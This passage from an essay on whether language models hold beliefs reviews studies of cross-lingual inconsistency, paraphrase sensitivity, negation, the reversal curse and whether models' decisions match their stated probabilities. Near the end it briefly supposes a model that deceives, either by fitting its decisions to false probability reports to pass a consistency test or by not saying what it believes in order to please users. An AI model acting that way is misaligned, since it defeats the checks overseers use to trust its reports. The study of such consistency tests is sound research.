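A model may also have the same leading answer in two languages but give it less reliably in one of them. Piratla and colleagues illustrate this with a question about when the organization Kreeda Bharti was established. The answer, 1992, comes from an article that exists only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers correctly in Hindi but often gets it wrong in Hebrew. Its Hebrew answers spread out around 1992, which suggests that it can at least partly use the fact in Hebrew, since guesses made without it would have no connection to that year.

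Their model of this is simple when there are only two possible answers. Let $p_s$ be the probability of the leading answer in the source language, where the fact comes from, and $p_t$ its probability in another language. Then:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \left(\frac{p_s}{1-p_s}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

The smaller $\gamma$ is, the less certain the model is in the second language. If it answers "1992" nine times out of ten in Hindi, the odds are 9 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the odds in Hebrew are the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so it answers "1992" three times out of four. That is still its most common answer, but 0.75 falls below the illustrative threshold for stable acceptance, which 0.9 meets. Pierre rejected in one language what he accepted in the other, but the model only wavers in Hebrew, as Odile did everywhere.

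To find out how common this is, Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in each language. For about 90 percent of the ECLeKTic questions, the average answer in the source language was about as close in meaning to the average in the other languages as correct answers are to one another. This suggests most disagreements come from wavering. But they combined the other 11 languages into one average, which could hide a steady disagreement in one of them. Questions about years provide better evidence. For these, they compared the most common answer in each pair of languages. The more consistently a model answered in the source language, the more often these answers matched, as the formula predicts.

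### Other reasons for different answers

Some questions have more than one true answer. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) asked four models the same questions repeatedly in six languages and compared how often each answer came up. The average difference between two languages was 0.41 for people's occupations, 0.40 for their cities of origin and 0.13 for capitals, where 0 means that each answer came up equally often in both languages. Someone can be both a singer and a politician, so a model that mentions one career in Korean and the other in Bulgarian may accept both propositions in both languages.

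Manev also told Gemma 3 12B, in English, to answer as someone from another country. In eight of nine comparisons, its answers became more like those it gave in that country's language. The model could therefore produce many of these answers in English but didn't do so by default, which is different from failing to recall them.

Other disagreements come from conflicting accounts in models' training text. For example, people who write in different languages often disagree about who owns a piece of land. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced questions about 251 disputed territories in 49 languages, and it describes a model that assigned one territory to Spain when asked in Spanish or English and to Morocco when asked in Arabic. That model is old, but the problem is general. The model may have learned both claims, so better recall wouldn't make its answers agree.

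If the model treats the territory as Spanish in one language and Moroccan in the other, its position is close to Pierre's. But it may instead be reporting what speakers of each language usually say, and "Spain claims it" and "Morocco claims it" can both be true. Asking the model in each language whether the territory is disputed, and which country's law residents have to follow, could help determine which is happening.

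The words themselves may also differ in meaning. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier survey about knowing how to do something. In one story, a person who has never skied learns about it from books and videos. 19 percent of English speakers said that this person knows how to ski, compared with 68 percent of Japanese speakers answering in Japanese. In another, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training. Here 79 percent of English speakers said that the person knows how, compared with 17 percent of Japanese speakers.

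The difference is reversed in the second story, so Japanese speakers can't just be more generous about what counts as knowledge. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the English and Japanese expressions stand for different concepts. Roughly, the English one seems to apply to people who can do the thing, and the Japanese one to people who have learned how it should be done.

If so, a bilingual person can say in Japanese that the reader of ski books "knows how to ski" and deny it in English without contradicting herself, because the two sentences express different propositions even though a dictionary would translate one as the other. Mizumoto and colleagues found that chatbots also answered such questions differently in the two languages, and that the answers varied from one chatbot to another. A model that followed each language's usage perfectly would score poorly for consistency, but it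 wouldn't have conflicting beliefs. Before counting different answers against a model, we have to check that the questions are about the same proposition.

### Comparing a model with Pierre

There is no such doubt about where somebody went to university. Diskind and colleagues asked a model in Italian which university gave Rubén Saúl Stiglitz, an Argentine legal scholar, his law degree. When they told it to translate the question into English before answering, it named the University of Buenos Aires. When they told it to choose the language in which it was most likely to find the information, it chose Spanish and correctly named the National University of La Plata.

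We can apply Kripke's principles to these answers much as he applied them to Pierre's. If we treat both answers as sincere assent, the model believes that Stiglitz got his law degree from La Plata, because of its Spanish answer, and that he got it from Buenos Aires, because of its English one. These beliefs conflict if he has only one law degree, as the question implies. And if the model isn't disposed to assent in English to "Stiglitz got his law degree from La Plata", then by the strengthened principle it doesn't believe this after all. We can't tell from the two outputs whether it would assent.

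However, Pierre couldn't have known that his two names belonged to one city, and that excuse doesn't apply to the model. The model itself wrote the English and Spanish versions of the question from the same Italian sentence, and copied the name "Rubén Saúl Stiglitz" into both.

In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) had GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, translate questions and then answer both the originals and its own translations. It often gave inconsistent answers, even about simple facts. Following Frege, they point out that someone who knows that "the morning star" and "the evening star" are names for Venus should say the same things about both. By that standard, a model that can translate a question should give the same answer to both versions.

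But a model can translate a name when asked and still fail to use the translation when recalling a fact. Ben could have told anyone that the bridge was closed, and he still drove toward it. The model in the Stiglitz example seems more like Ben than Pierre, because the information it needs is available but doesn't come up when it works in English. Some of the models Liu and colleagues tested are more like Pierre, since they couldn't match a person's name across languages. Schwitzgebel's term "peripheral ignorance" would suit them.

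Two outputs aren't enough to apply the test of stable acceptance. But suppose the model names La Plata nearly every time in Spanish and Buenos Aires nearly every time in English. If using either language is an ordinary circumstance for the model, it is in the gap about both propositions. Its ability to translate the name makes no difference, because the test depends on what the model accepts, not why. If it reliably named La Plata in 11 of 12 languages and wavered only in the other, we could say it believed he studied there. If it wavered in half of them, it would be in the gap even if La Plata were its most common answer in every language.

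If a model doesn't understand a language, its failures in that language aren't evidence that it lacks a belief, and the same is true of people. But we can't excuse every failure in this way. Llama-3B did little better than guessing on the Arabic claims, yet the true ones could be identified by applying the probe to its internal activity, so it must have understood a good deal of what it read.

### Showing the model both answers

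Pierre would see his mistake if a friend told him that Londres is London. The equivalent for the model would be to show it both of its answers about Stiglitz and ask which is right. It might then resolve the conflict by settling on either La Plata or Buenos Aires.

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, ran an experiment that comes close to this. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. They had changed a fact in the English article so that the two conflicted. The fact was too recent for the models to have known it already. On average, the models gave the answer from the non-English article 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in that article's language than when asked in English.

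The effect also appeared when the researchers put the altered fact in the other article. GPT-5.5 then gave the English article's answer 76.5 percent of the time when asked in English and 20.4 percent of the time when asked in the other language. When only one article contained the fact, GPT-5.5 and the other large models generally found it whichever language the question was in, so the difference wasn't due to an inability to read one of the articles.

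So a model can favor the account in the language of the question even when it is given both. But the experiment doesn't show how a model would treat a conflict between its own answers. These models had no earlier view to defend or give up, and nothing in the articles showed which account was right, so they may have used the user's language to choose one. A model asked directly about the conflict might answer differently.

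A model may also avoid the conflict by repeating itself. Diskind and colleagues found that when a model answered the same question in several languages in turn within one output, the answer stayed the same in 99 percent of cases. A model that had just written "La Plata" in Spanish would probably write it again in English. The answers would then agree, but that isn't much evidence that the model has compared two accounts and rejected one.

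Suppose the model does compare its answers, decides on La Plata and treats that answer as true in both languages for the rest of the conversation. Its weights haven't changed, so if somebody starts a new conversation in English, it will probably name Buenos Aires again. New conversations are among the ordinary circumstances in which the question comes up, so the test still puts the model in the gap. Pierre would need to see the atlas only once, because he would remember it. The model would leave the gap only if its developers trained it further or if it had a memory that carried the correction into later conversations in every language.

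## A model that answers differently when the question is reworded

Rewording a question within one language, a much smaller change than translating it, can also change a model's answer. Faghih and colleagues reworded questions from four standard tests, discarding any version that kept most of the original words or failed two automatic checks that it meant the same. People read about 1,250 pairs of original and reworded questions and judged that both versions asked exactly the same thing in 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on the test.

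Rewording the questions barely changed the models' total scores, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. GPT-4.1 got 38.3 percent of the SimpleQA questions right in their original wording, and 38.4 percent when the researchers scored each question by the model's most common result across all its wordings. Yet for 13.9 percent of the questions, the most common result differed from the original one.

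This helps explain why rewording seemed to make no difference in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 13 models about 2,150 facts in two phrasings, one close to Wikipedia's and one more natural, and none of their 104 statistical comparisons showed a significant difference. But they compared results over whole sets of questions, where changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so answers about particular facts could still have changed.

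Typing errors tend to lower accuracy more than careful rewording does. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered six multiple-choice tests in several ways. Typos, odd spacing and similar changes lowered accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Rewording the questions lowered it by up to 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in ordinary use. Some earlier effects were much larger. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which formatting alone made a difference of 76 points.

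Stronger models generally answer more consistently when a question is reworded. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini tended to give the same yes or no to nearly every rewording, while Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split. However, Yu and colleagues found that larger models still failed noticeably often when failing on any one of several rewordings counted as a failure.

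### Chance or wording?

A model can also contradict itself when the prompt stays the same. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) tested five models on the same 270 prompts, ten times each. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0 percent of the prompts consistently, and Claude 4.7 answered 92.2 percent consistently. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude 4.7 said in one answer that it guarantees encryption and validates the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. So if a model gives different answers to two wordings of a question, the change in wording may not be the cause.

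Suppose a model accepts a proposition with probability $a(w)$ when the question has wording $w$, and let $\bar a$ be the average over wordings. If we count acceptance as 1 and anything else as 0, the variance of a single answer has two parts:

$$\bar a(1-\bar a) = \operatorname{mean}_w\big[a(w)(1-a(w))\big] + \operatorname{var}_w\big[a(w)\big]$$

The first part comes from chance and the second from wording. A model that accepts the proposition half the time under each of two wordings is like Odile. It has a variance of 0.25, all from chance. A model that always accepts it under one wording and never under the other is like Pierre. It has the same variance, but all from wording.

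One answer per wording isn't enough to tell these models apart. Romanou and colleagues estimate that changes to the prompt account for more than a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' results, and about half for most of the open models. They ran each version only once, so they treat these figures as upper limits. As Messing points out, setting the temperature to zero only hides how uncertain the model was when two tokens were almost equally probable.

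The number of samples needed depends on the size of the difference. If a model says yes five times out of five under one wording and no five times out of five under another, chance is a poor explanation. With a true rate of one half under both, a split that clean would happen about once in 500 tries. Smaller differences take more work. The standard formula for comparing two rates $a_1$ and $a_2$ gives the number of samples per wording for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm:

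$$n \approx 7.8 \times \frac{a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)}{(a_1-a_2)^2}$$

It takes about 29 samples of each wording to distinguish a rate of 0.9 from 0.6, and nearly 200 to distinguish 0.9 from 0.8. Calderon and colleagues used eight samples per question and showed that this estimates the overall share of facts a model gets right to within about half a percentage point. Eight samples are too few to classify a single fact, because a model that answers correctly three times in four will get all eight right about a tenth of the time.

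Taking more samples of one wording can't make up for testing too few wordings. Suppose one ordinary wording in ten makes a model fail. Someone who tries five wordings at random has a 59 percent chance of missing all the bad ones, and it takes 29 to bring that risk below 5 percent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models kept producing new answers with each added paraphrase, up to the five tested. A sensible plan for one proposition is therefore to try about 30 wordings a few times each, then take 30 or more fresh samples of any that seem to give a different result, since a few may look different by chance.

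### When "yes" doesn't mean yes

An English speaker who doesn't agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "Yes" or "No" and mean the same thing. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) looked for this ambiguity in 1.1 million replies to questions about moral stories. They used six languages and eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. They interpreted each reply that had to open with yes or no in two ways. First, they used a fixed rule that counted "yes" as affirming the word in the question, such as "wrong". They also had another model judge what the whole sentence meant.

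The two readings conflicted in 3.3 percent of replies to plain questions, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", and in 31.3 percent of replies to negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" In a sample of the conflicts after negative questions, stronger judges sided with the sentence more than 90 percent of the time. The sentences also closely matched what the models said about the same stories when they could answer freely. So the models had mostly kept their judgments but used "yes" differently after negative questions.

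The use of "yes" varied even within English. After "Don't you think it was wrong?", "yes" nearly always came with a statement that the act was wrong. After "Do you not agree?", it usually came with "I do not agree". Asking "Is it false that...?" instead avoids the problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses this wording and points out that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound as if the speaker expects a yes.

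Models can also miss a "not" altogether. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested models on negated versions of prompts they had answered correctly, so that the old answer was now wrong. The models changed their answers in only 28.9 to 62.6 percent of cases, and less often when they had been more confident. A model that answers "Saudi Arabia" both when asked where Al Shashai comes from and when asked where he doesn't come from has more likely missed the "not" than accepted a contradiction.

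Even plain questions produce habits that have little to do with the subject. Let $q_1$ be the share of replies that judge an act wrong when the question is "Was it wrong?", and $q_2$ the share that do so when the question is "Was it right?". Huang and colleagues separate the judgment $s$ from the bias $b$:

$$s = \frac{q_1+q_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{q_1-q_2}{2}$$

If $q_1$ is 0.60 and $q_2$ is 0.82, then $s$ is 0.71 and $b$ is −0.11. The researchers found the same value of $b$ on average, which means that models lean toward "no" whichever question they get. When models chose between two lettered statements, they also picked the second about 10 percentage points more often than the first. Asking both questions and listing the options in both orders cancels out these biases.

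Models took a clear side in 85 percent of replies when they could answer in their own words, and in 99 percent when they had to answer with a single letter. A forced choice can therefore make a model with no view seem to accept a claim.

### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can normally say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often can't do this. A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to name A when asked about B.

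"The Reversal Curse" tested GPT-3 models after further training on invented facts about fictional celebrities. Thirty facts put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and another 30 put the name first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. For the description-first facts, the largest model produced the right name from a description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description from a name only 0.1 percent of the time. For the name-first facts, it was right 50 percent of the time in the trained order and never in the reverse order. Given a description from these facts, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one.

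The models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, but training on a fact in one order didn't enable them to recall it in the other.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. Given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it said that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They reduced it by also training models on reversed text, with names left intact.

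Newer models do much better with real facts. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it could recall 82.9 percent when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74 percent when the question reversed that order. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. This doesn't show that the original effect has gone, because GPT-5's training data may have included many of these facts in both orders.

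In multiple-choice versions, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on the others, and four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the connection in both directions and have trouble only with recall.

### Failing to name him and failing to accept it

The question "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" doesn't state that Tom Cruise is her son, so it gives a model no chance to say yes or no to that proposition. If the model names another man as her only son, it has rejected the proposition by asserting something incompatible with it. If it says that it doesn't know, it hasn't accepted the proposition on this occasion, but it might still say yes to "Is Tom Cruise her son?"

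That yes is weak evidence of belief unless the model also says no to false alternatives. If it says yes for 90 percent of real sons and 85 percent of randomly chosen men, its answers hardly depend on who her son is. Similarly, guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question gives the right answer a quarter of the time.

Recognizing a fact isn't enough for belief either. We use most of our beliefs without being reminded of them, as when someone who wants a beer goes to the fridge. A model that agreed that Cruise was Pfeiffer's son whenever someone suggested it, but never used the fact unprompted, would be in the gap, like Konstantin's old friend. If the model used the fact correctly everywhere except when asked to name her son, we could treat that failure as a narrow exception and say that the model believed the fact.

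Calderon and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a model knows a fact only if it is right more than half the time on each of four questions, two in each direction. GPT-5 had stored 95 percent of the facts, but met this standard for only 62 percent of them without reasoning and 84 percent with it. The 62 percent figure probably understates what GPT-5 believes, since failing any one of the four questions excludes a fact. It is still a better guide to what GPT-5 believes than the 95 percent figure, which includes facts that GPT-5 could produce only when given the original passage.

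### Answering a different question

Models sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer was always yes, because the user had just stated the belief. But half of the 1,000 statements used for X were false, and the models were right 28 percentage points less often on those than on the rest.

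This gap between true and false claims depended on the wording. It was 50 points for "I vaguely remember that X" and 49 for "I am certain that X". For "I seriously doubt that X" it was −14, so the models did better when X was false. We would expect this pattern if they were checking whether X was true instead of reading what the user said, because they would then deny that the user believed something false or doubted something true.

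The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In 43 percent of a sample of this reasoning, the models mainly checked whether X was true. On false claims, answers that followed such checking were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the rest. In a further experiment with "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent when the prompt forbade fact-checking, and fell to 37.2 percent when the prompt required it. So the models could often do the task once the prompt made clear which question to answer.

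These results concern the beliefs that models attribute to users, not the models' own beliefs. If a model says "no" when asked whether the user believes X, that might be evidence that the model rejects X, but only if it was answering whether X is true. We can't tell from the "no" alone which question it was answering. A better way to find out whether a model accepts X is to ask whether X is true, without mentioning the user's opinion.

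### Which rewordings count

For ordinary facts, two yes-or-no questions are about the same proposition if there is no possible situation in which the right answer to one is yes and to the other is no. (This test doesn't work in mathematics, where every truth holds in all situations.) *Brittlebench*, by Romanou and colleagues, uses a looser criterion, accepting a change if it keeps the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to reach it. That works well enough for typos and spacing, which are most of what they tested, but it would also allow "What is the capital of France?" to be replaced with "Which city is the Louvre in?" The answer to both is Paris, but one can believe either fact without believing the other.

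Replacing a term with its opposite or reversing a sentence may not preserve the belief being tested. An act can be neither right nor wrong, so a model can deny that it was right without accepting that it was wrong. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" isn't always a valid reversal of "A is B". Someone who believes that Tereshkova was a cosmonaut can correctly answer "Who was a cosmonaut?" with "Yuri Gagarin".

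DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* raises the question of what to say about a model that argues for a claim and denies it in a slightly different context. If the user requested an argument for the claim, there is no conflict to explain, because arguing for a claim on request, as a lawyer does, is different from saying that it is true.

The table applies these points to the proposition that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother.

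| Prompt | Is it about the same proposition? | How to interpret the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is Tom Cruise's mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer? | Yes | "Yes" is acceptance |
| Is Tom Cruise a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer? | Yes, reversed | "Yes" is acceptance |
| Isn't Mary Lee Pfeiffer Tom Cruise's mother? | Yes | Go by the whole sentence and ignore the opening word |
| Is it false that she is his mother? | It is about the negation | "No" is acceptance |
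| Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? | The prompt doesn't state it | "Tom Cruise" is acceptance; "I don't know" may be only a failure of recall |
| Do I believe that she is his mother? | No, it is about the user | Leave it out |
| Write a speech arguing that she is his mother. | It doesn't ask whether this is true | Leave it out |

A rewording also has to be an ordinary way of bringing up the subject. The program that Yu and colleagues trained shows that misleading wordings exist, but not how often a user would happen to write one. If a model accepts a proposition in 29 ordinary wordings and fails only on one that a program had to search for, the failure is a fluke, like Jane's failure to recognize her brother.

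Messing recommends keeping the answer format and the amount of reasoning fixed when comparing wordings, because changing them may change what the comparison measures. A test of belief can still vary each of them separately, since the proposition stays the same. If a model accepts a proposition only when it reasons first, we should report that instead of averaging the two conditions.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats having coherent beliefs as a trait that a model shows more or less consistently over a chosen set of inputs. The result depends on that set, so it is best to choose the wordings before seeing the answers. Someone who chose them afterwards could make the same model look steady or erratic.

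## A model whose decisions are checked against its stated probabilities

A model could give the same answer in every language and wording and still make decisions that don't depend on it. If a doctor tells everyone that a patient probably has kidney disease but sees no point in testing or treating him, we start to doubt that she believes it.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief in terms of action. On his definition, people believe something if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if that belief and their other beliefs were true. They desire something if they tend to act in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true. Someone who wants to stay dry and believes it will rain takes an umbrella, whether or not anyone asks her about the weather.

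Because each half of the definition refers to the other, a single choice doesn't reveal a belief. A doctor who orders no test may think that the patient is healthy or that the test costs too much. With a language model, an experimenter can reduce this problem by stating the costs and benefits in the prompt. If the model weighs its options by them, its choices show how likely it takes the disease to be.

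### Sixteen questions about one patient

Alex Smolin, an economist, and Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, used this method in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas.

In the medical cases, a model read a short profile and judged whether the person had chronic kidney disease. One profile describes a 70-year-old man who reports no high blood pressure or diabetes. Other cases came from Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them. The model read a transcript containing what one innocent player could know, and judged whether a particular other player was a werewolf. The remaining cases were social science experiments with two conditions, and the model forecast whether the first would produce a higher average result. In one experiment, people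 read about either rising share prices or a phone company's network, then said how blue-collar workers had fared over the past year.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three of them asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice between five ranges. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 set terms for the decision, in three forms at four levels. At one level, the terms were:

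- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 percent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

Anyone who wants only the best average outcome should treat these three as the same decision. The other levels corresponded to thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 percent. Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering.

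### One number behind the answers

If a model has a degree of belief about a patient, a single number should go a long way toward explaining all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number $z$. It lies between 0 and 1, and nobody observes it directly. For each yes-or-no decision $j$, they link it to the probability $P_j$ that the model says yes:

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

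$\alpha_j$ is the model's general tendency to answer yes to that prompt, and $\beta_j$ is how sharply its choice depends on $z$. Both stay the same from patient to patient, while $z$ changes. Suppose that for some bet $\beta_j$ is 2 and $\alpha_j$ is about 1.39, the logarithm of 4. The odds that the model accepts are then $4 \times (z/(1-z))^2$. If $z$ is 0.6, the odds are 9 to 1, so the model accepts nine times in ten. It accepts half the time if $z$ is one third and about 5 percent of the time if $z$ is 0.1. In the formula for the numerical reports, the reports scatter around $z$, so we can read $z$ as a probability.

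The formula requires a higher $z$ to always make a yes more likely, and it requires the answers to be related only through $z$. These restrictions matter because a flexible enough formula could encode any pattern of answers in a single number. In a blog post, Wilder explains that a perfectly predictable system may have no beliefs, and that we can explain any behavior by crediting a system with strange enough beliefs and preferences. So we need some standard for how a roughly rational agent's beliefs and choices fit together.

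Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to most of the cases and tested it on cases they had set aside. They estimated $z$ from a model's three likelihood answers to predict its 13 decisions, then estimated $z$ from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by how often they correctly ranked pairs of cases with different answers, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

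In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula without one of the three forms, one of the three areas, or both, and then predicted the decisions they had left out. For the strongest models, the predictions were still highly accurate. For example, after fitting the formula to such a model's non-betting decisions about patients and experiments, one could use its other decisions about a Werewolf player to predict fairly well which bets it would take on that player. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate without examples from the same setting.

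Giving each case a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. One can therefore usually predict how such a model will decide in cases like these by asking it how likely the event is.

Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which they could read all 16 of a model's answers. This excluded 37 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases but almost none of GPT-5.6's, which weakens the comparison between models because the dropped cases may have been unusual.

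### Refusing a good bet

Suppose a model says that a patient has a 60 percent chance of kidney disease, but declines the bet that gains 2 points if he has it and loses 1 if he doesn't. On average, accepting the bet would gain

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.8 \text{ points},$$

and declining it gains nothing. The bet is worth taking at any probability above one third. So either the model doesn't take the disease to be 60 percent likely, or it isn't simply trying to gain points.

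Its answers about other patients can help us decide. The table shows an invented model's answers about three of them.

| Stated probability | Told to screen at 33.3 percent or more | Offered the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Doesn't screen | Declines |
| 60% | Screens | Declines |
| 80% | Screens | Accepts |

The model's answers about the second patient don't match, but a single degree of belief for each patient explains every answer in the table. The model screens when its degree of belief is above one third and bets only when it is above about 0.7. Anyone who knew these two cutoffs could predict its answers about the next patient. If it had accepted the bet at 20 percent and declined it at 80 percent, no single degree of belief would explain its choices.

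Smolin and Wilder found mismatches of this kind in weaker models. For each form of the decision, they calculated the $z$ at which a model was equally likely to say yes or no, and compared it with the threshold the prompt implied. Weaker models often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision in another form. The strongest model came closest to the implied thresholds, and its results differed little between forms. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. They leave open whether reluctance to bet is irrational, since a cautious person might also turn down a bet that is good on average.

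Under the test of stable acceptance, whether refusing a bet counts against the model's believing that the patient probably has the disease depends on its other bets. If the model refuses every such bet when its stated probability is below 70 percent, we can excuse the refusal, as we excused Joe for keeping quiet about his beer. That excuse doesn't work if the model accepts the same bet on patients it says have a 40 percent chance of having the disease.

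Small models can contradict themselves more directly. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters, each of which gave a probability and a decision in the same reply. In one case, the model had to decide whether to support a student who had passed none of his courses. Unnecessary support would cost 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out would cost 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the risk of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they gave.

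The stated probabilities also changed when the prompt included costs, by about 0.16 to 0.24 on average after allowing for chance. This is harder to excuse than a refused bet, because the cost of helping a student is no evidence about whether he will drop out, and caution about risk should affect only how the model acts on a probability.

Reasoning reduced the contradictory decisions to between 5 and 8 percent for three of the six models. Further training helped all six. Yamin and colleagues trained each model to keep to the probability it had given before it saw any costs, and to choose accordingly. The improvement carried over to new subjects, but less well to new ways of describing the payoffs. A model that has learned to handle bets and insurance may still contradict its stated probability when the same decision is presented as a choice between a certain payment and an uncertain one.

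### What one number leaves out

Smolin and Wilder's cases each concern a single event that either happens or doesn't, so their results don't show whether a model's beliefs about several related events are consistent. For example, a Werewolf player has to divide her suspicion among everyone at the table, but the study measures suspicion of only one player. Each decision is also separate from the others, whereas many beliefs matter throughout a long task, as when someone has to keep remembering that a bridge is closed. The study also covers only three areas, which is a small sample.

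A stated probability may also leave out something that the model's decisions reveal. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations. If a stated probability sums up everything a model can tell about a patient, also knowing the model's diagnosis shouldn't help anyone guess who is really ill. But adding the diagnosis reduced the error of such guesses by about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15 percent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. A sophisticated deceiver could still pass this kind of test by making its decisions fit its false reports.

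Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all of these results and still deny that models have beliefs. For an interpretationist, predicting strong models this well is most of what it takes to show that they have beliefs. A representationalist would still want to find the state inside the model that plays the role of $z$.

### Do the choices serve a goal?

On Stalnaker's definition, a model can have beliefs only if it also has desires. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but are less sure that the models pursue goals. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them.

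They don't think it matters that most models act only by producing text, since a person who could only write messages might still have beliefs and desires. Their best examples are models that write software, which may break a large task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such a model wants to satisfy the user and believes certain things about the code. However, the user supplies the goal, the model often starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its training and instructions may conflict.

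Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One possible answer is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. They also suggest that a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things in different conversations because it doesn't always say what it believes.

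The second suggestion is hard to test, because a decision is also text that might please the user. It also has less to explain now, because the strongest models' decisions in Smolin and Wilder's cases mostly fit their stated probabilities. These results show that a strong model can take on a goal from its instructions and act on what it takes to be likely. They can't show whether a model has any goals of its own, because the prompts told the models which errors were serious and how many points they could win.

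### Goldstein's argument that models must be incoherent

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that predicting words is the wrong kind of process for producing coherent beliefs and choices. When asked how likely an event is, a model estimates which answer is likely to come next in the text, which is different from estimating how likely the event is.

His example has two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model divides its token probability among three opinions about them:

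| Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent because its last figure is the sum of the two before it. Suppose the program always gives the most probable answer. It will give 30 percent for A and 40 percent for B. For "A or B", it will give 30 percent, because the lower two rows both have that figure and their combined weight is 0.6. But its answers for A and B add up to 70 percent.

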